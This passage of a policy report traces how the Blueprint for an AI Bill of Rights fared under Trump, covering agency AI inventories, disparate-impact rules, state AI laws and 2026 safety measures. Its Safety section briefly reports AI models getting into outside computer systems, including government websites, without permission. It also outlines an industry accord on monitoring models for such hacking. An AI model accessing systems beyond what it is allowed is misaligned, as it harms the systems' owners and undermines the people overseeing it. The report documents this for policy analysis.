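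Staff who stayed in government may have helped Biden-era text survive. Lynne Parker worked on AI policy at OSTP in Trump's first term, under Biden, and again in Trump's second term, and she welcomed the new memos in a White House (2025) release. Michael Kratsios, who now runs OSTP, served in both Trump administrations but not under Biden, so his experience better explains the adherence to the 2020 order than the survival of Biden-era text. Friedler and Selbst also give a practical reason, that redoing the memo from scratch would have required a lot of work and another round of public comment.

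The Blueprint's practical advice probably survived because Congress and Trump's own earlier order required a memo, and Biden's staff had left a detailed draft that included the advice and already met most of the requirements. Trump's officials cut the parts of the draft they disliked.

### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, three months after the new memo, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which brought "bias" back into federal AI policy with a different meaning. Under the order, agencies may buy a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, only if it follows two principles. It should put factual accuracy first, and its developers should not build ideological positions into it. Trump's main example of such a position was diversity, equity and inclusion.

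OMB's December 2025 guidance told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to obtain documentation from vendors, such as acceptable use policies and summaries of a model's design and limits. Under the order, a vendor that breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

The order does little about the unfairness addressed by the Blueprint's discrimination principle, which concerns how people fare when an organization relies on an automated system. It covers what language models write, so it doesn't apply to a statistical model that scores benefit claims, however unequal the results. The order and the principle could conflict when an agency uses a chatbot-style model to screen people. A vendor that adjusted the model to treat groups more equally might worry about breaching the neutrality terms, especially as Trump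 listed "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas he objected to.

Rules for purchasing AI are still developing. Around the start of October 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, issued a long-awaited contract clause on AI. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported relief among people who had commented on the clause, and concern about how it would work in practice.

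### How agencies have complied

Compliance was already uneven under Biden. Agencies reported more than 1,700 AI uses in 2024, about three times as many as the year before, according to the science policy group FAS. Friedler and Selbst found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had obtained extensions for almost all its rights- or safety-impacting uses, but had assessed the others thoroughly. The Justice Department took no extensions and listed the key risks as "None" for every deployed use it had to assess. One of these was ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system whose problems were described in a report the department had funded.

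The 2025 OMB memo's deadline for high-impact AI fell on 3 April 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, though its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, which exempted them. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) were among those that had posted no update.

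Waivers have hardly mattered so far. The one FedScoop described excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, though the Energy Department did not class the tool as high-impact. The National Archives plans to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Agencies have little need for waivers because they can decide that a use isn't high-impact.

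DHS has done this often. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that in January 2026 DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not". For most of the 46, DHS said the AI only supported decisions and was not a principal basis for them. These included a tool from the data company Palantir that helps immigration officers find information in records such as warrants. DHS's reason may be accurate for some of these tools, but the agency that wants to use the software also makes the judgment.

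Even uses that DHS classed as high-impact lacked safeguards. Since May 2025, officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces or fingerprints. In January, ICE had still not finished an impact assessment or set up a way for people to appeal.

DHS updated its inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. The update filled in many gaps, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found odd revisions. ICE moved a license plate reader back to "pilot", which can exempt it from the minimum practices, although it had been operating since September 2025. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a traveler identity tool without explanation and deleted the safeguard information it had entered earlier. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which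 it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants awaiting a decision were to disappear. This was the kind of individual risk scoring that worried OSTP, though DHS gave no sign that the memo prompted the retirement.

Outside reviewers disagree about DHS's openness. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in February that the January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. The GAO's finding covered only whether the required entries were there, which is weak evidence that the public can judge the risks, and it came before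 the July deletions.

The clearest dispute over classification is at the Small Business Administration (SBA). The agency published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). That September, its inspector general pointed out that the inventory omitted a pilot that used AI to look for fraud in pandemic relief loans. The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

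The inspector general has the stronger argument. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes detecting fraud against government services, and the SBA (2026) had announced in July that its Palantir software would support criminal enforcement. The SBA might have relied on the exemption for pilots, but that exemption requires certification by the chief AI officer, and the SBA reportedly argued instead that the use was not high-impact. It has since agreed to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

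Hiring may be the next area to lose its high-impact classification. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OMB's list of high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening for federal jobs, so the advice depends on treating the AI as an aid to the person who decides.

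Agencies also need staff to provide human oversight. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports this complaint from an IT official at the Agriculture Department, which is trying to improve its use of AI with fewer resources. The 2025 OMB memo makes no exception for short staffing when the AI is high-impact, so a department that cannot provide suitable human oversight must obtain a waiver or stop using the system.

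## What became of the five principles in federal policy on private companies' AI?

Neither Biden nor Trump made private companies follow the Blueprint. Under Biden, companies had to obey older laws, such as those against discrimination in hiring and lending, and federal agencies published guidance on how these laws applied to software. Under Trump, agencies have withdrawn much of that guidance, and he has told them to give low priority to cases of unintentional discrimination. Federal safety policy now focuses less on faulty software that harms individuals and more on advanced models that could threaten national security. The administration's privacy proposals mainly protect children, and it has not proposed a general right to an explanation or to human review. The laws closest to the Blueprint are state laws, and state legislators have continued to pass AI laws despite Trump's campaign against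 them.

### Discrimination

Federal agencies removed guidance on discriminatory software soon after Trump took office. The EEOC, which enforces the laws against job discrimination, did so after Andrea Lucas became acting chair. According to Cooley, it removed a May 2023 document that advised employers to check whether AI tools had adverse impacts on protected groups, advice on software that screens out people with disabilities, and a fact sheet on wearable devices that track workers' heart rate or fatigue. The Labor Department removed its advice that federal contractors monitor their systems for adverse impact, and a guide to best practices for protecting workers. The housing department's guidance on tenant screening also disappeared, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive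 business practices, later deleted some of its posts on AI.

Guidance only explains existing law, so removing it did not legalize software that unlawfully rejected disabled applicants in 2024. The EEOC's enforcement plan, which gave priority to employers' use of AI, also stayed in force at first, because only a quorum of commissioners could change it. But employers no longer had the government's advice on how to test their tools.

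On 23 April 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Much of this guidance rested on that legal theory. Under it, women who sue over a hiring tool like the one in the Blueprint must first show that it selects them at a substantially lower rate than men. The employer can then defend the tool as a business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the women can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

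According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), agencies were to give disparate-impact cases low priority and reassess pending investigations and lawsuits. Trump also told the attorney general to repeal or amend the regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that apply disparate impact to organizations receiving federal money. On 10 December 2025, the Justice Department eliminated the relevant parts of its own regulations, with immediate effect and no public comment. A month earlier, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules.

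None of this repealed a statute. The law firm Hunton's *New Executive Order Seeks To Limit Disparate Impact Liability* points out that the order leaves federal discrimination law and court precedent unchanged. Workers, tenants and state attorneys general can still sue under federal law. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so only the federal government could enforce the Title VI rules that the Justice Department has now eliminated.

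Private lawsuits are also a poor substitute for government enforcement when software causes the harm. A rejected applicant rarely knows that a program scored her, let alone how it scored others, whereas an agency can demand the records. Finding a better alternative to the tool can be complicated and expensive too.

Trump argues that disparate-impact liability treats any difference in outcomes as near-proof of discrimination, pushes employers into "racial balancing" and violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights replies that a difference alone is never enough to win a case, which refutes the first argument. It also notes that the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015, which seriously weakens the constitutional argument.

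The worry about racial balancing is better founded. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidates had scored high enough and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself racial discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that the exam was unlawful. Employers do face pressure to balance by race, but the law already forbids them to do so without good reason.

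In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from its risk management framework. Companies use the framework voluntarily, so the instruction did not change anyone's legal duties. The plan did not list "harmful bias", the framework's term for unfairness, so NIST could in principle comply and still advise companies to test for unequal results.

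### The campaign against state AI laws

The day after the Justice Department changed its Title VI regulations, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which targets state AI laws. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that 50 sets of rules would make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups, and that the US needed a single "minimally burdensome" standard to win the AI race. He also accused states of making companies "embed ideological bias" in their models. He singled out only Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

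Parts of Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, resemble an enforceable version of the Blueprint. Companies that used AI in important decisions about jobs, housing, loans or healthcare had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and assess their systems regularly. They also had to tell people they were using AI, explain any decision that went against someone, and give that person a chance to correct wrong data and appeal.

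Trump's complaint about false results is weak. The Colorado law defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so it did not demand equal results for every group. A hiring score is an estimate, so correcting one that underrates women makes it more accurate. The complaint would have more force if a model's accurate predictions differed between groups and a company distorted them out of caution, but the business necessity defense exists for that situation.

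The argument for one national standard is much better. A small company that sells hiring software across the country would have to follow every state's rules, and many of its customers would gain little from the differences. But this is an argument for uniform rules, which could still be strict. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025) similarly argues that a national framework could ideally expand safeguards for everyone, but that under this administration the likely result is a "regulatory vacuum". It suggested that the administration adopt the Blueprint instead. Adoption would have been a striking reversal, but it would have placed no new duties on private companies unless Congress passed a law or a regulator used its existing powers.

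The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, wants federal rules to distinguish child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Taken at face value, that distinction leaves room for the Blueprint's notice principle, because telling loan applicants that software contributed to their rejection does not impose an ideology.

Trump told his officials to put pressure on the states because he could not cancel their laws by executive order. The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the most onerous laws and, as far as federal law allowed, bar states that had them from receiving some federal broadband money. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. He also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices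 overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights considers the legal arguments for overriding state laws weak. A group of experts who briefed state legislators in January 2026 expected the order to create administrative obstacles for states and lead to litigation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence*.

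### Safety

Trump has done more on AI safety in 2026 than his first-year policies suggested he would, but little of it concerns failures like that of the sepsis model described in the Blueprint. The new federal measures deal with advanced models that can hack computers or help someone make a weapon.

Trump ended the safety-test reporting introduced by Biden's Executive Order 14110. His order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, introduced a voluntary arrangement. Officials were to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

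Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory license or approval. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

Officials finished the framework for these reviews in early August, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There are good reasons to keep tests of hacking ability secret, but it is harder to see why the public can't know how companies take part. OSTP had wanted independent evaluations of automated systems to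 be public whenever possible.

In September, AI companies disclosed further cases of their models getting into outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI's models had reached US and Australian government websites. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

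*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team should check that the controls work. An outside auditor should also assess the controls, and a committee of independent board members should oversee the process.

The accord's outside auditor comes closest to what the Blueprint called for, but the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told reporters the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei's description is more accurate,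 since a company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it.

The change of focus is understandable, since AI models were not breaking into government websites when OSTP wrote the Blueprint. But hospitals still buy prediction software, and none of the 2026 measures would make a vendor test it on local patients first. The administration relies on existing regulators and industry-written standards for that.

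### Privacy, notice and human review

The administration's fullest proposal for private companies is the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations to Congress that the White House published on 20 March 2026. It changes no law by itself. Cooley's *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026) summarizes the framework's seven parts, which cover children, communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, the workforce and state laws.

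The privacy proposals are mainly for children. The White House asked Congress to require parental controls on children's accounts, privacy-protecting age checks, and features to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The most relevant proposal for adults is a possible federal law against unauthorized AI copies of a person's voice or likeness.

The White House AI framework contains nothing like the Blueprint's demand that companies seek consent for each new use of someone's data. EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) criticizes the recommendations for never mentioning general privacy protections or AI's use of personal data. The Blueprint's data privacy principle had never become a general federal rule for companies. Existing federal privacy statutes mostly cover particular kinds of information, such as medical records.

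The framework also omits notice, explanation and human review. The White House proposed a way for Americans to seek redress when a federal agency censors expression on an AI platform or dictates what information the platform provides, but no equivalent for someone whose insurer relied on a faulty score.

Lending is a partial exception to the lack of notice, because older federal law generally requires a lender that rejects an application to give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, whether or not it used software. But the applicant has no federal right to have a person reconsider the decision, and people refused a job or an apartment have no general federal right to an explanation of how an algorithm evaluated them.

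The White House's framework could also weaken protections that states have added. States could still enforce general laws, including those on consumer protection and fraud, but could not "unduly burden" lawful activity merely because it is done with AI. Screening job applicants is lawful, so a company could argue that a special duty to disclose AI screening is an undue burden. A court might disagree, and much would depend on how Congress wrote the law.

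### Bills in Congress

Congress has not enacted the five principles. The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, first introduced in 2024, would come closest to enacting the one on discrimination. Unlike the Blueprint, the bill would create rules that people could enforce. It would prohibit companies from using algorithms that discriminate, including through disparate impact, in important decisions such as those about jobs, housing and credit. It would also require independent audits before and after companies deploy algorithms for these decisions.

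In July 2026 Markey grouped his AI bills into an "AI accountability agenda". Stan (2026), in *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech*, put their number at close to a dozen, covering subjects from data centers to workplace surveillance. *Author of the 1996 Telecom Act, Sen. Markey* (Saxena, 2026) also covers the plan. In early December, civil rights were still one of the agenda's six parts, and the AI Civil Rights Act was still a bill, as were others such as the No Robot Bosses Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

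The administration's preferred law has not passed either. In June, a bipartisan House draft on AI met "withering criticism" from leading members of both parties, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News. Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills.

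### What the states have done

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective 2026, to prohibit employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination. Cooley gives the example of a tool that excludes applicants from certain zip codes. In January 2025, New Jersey's civil rights division published guidance on how the state's discrimination law applies to algorithms. The EEOC took down similar guidance soon afterward.

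California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, prohibits employers from leaving discipline and firing decisions to AI alone. This is a modest version of the Blueprint's human alternatives principle because it requires a person to take part in the decision but doesn't let workers opt out of the software. Earlier that month Newsom had signed laws on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. He also vetoed several bills that labor groups supported, including one to restrict the replacement of mental health workers with AI.

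Trump's order has not had the effect he wanted. Six months after he signed it, the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld any money, according to the article carried by ABC News. States had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before, including some from Republicans.

Legislators have backed away from broad bills, though, including ones that would hold developers responsible for biased systems, and now favor narrower rules on subjects such as chatbots for children and AI in the workplace. The threat of federal action may have contributed, but governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed several of the broader measures because they thought them too hard on the industry. In August 2025, more than three months before Trump signed the order, Colorado legislators postponed the start of their law from February to June 2026 because of business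 opposition. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the law, arguing that it violated freedom of speech.
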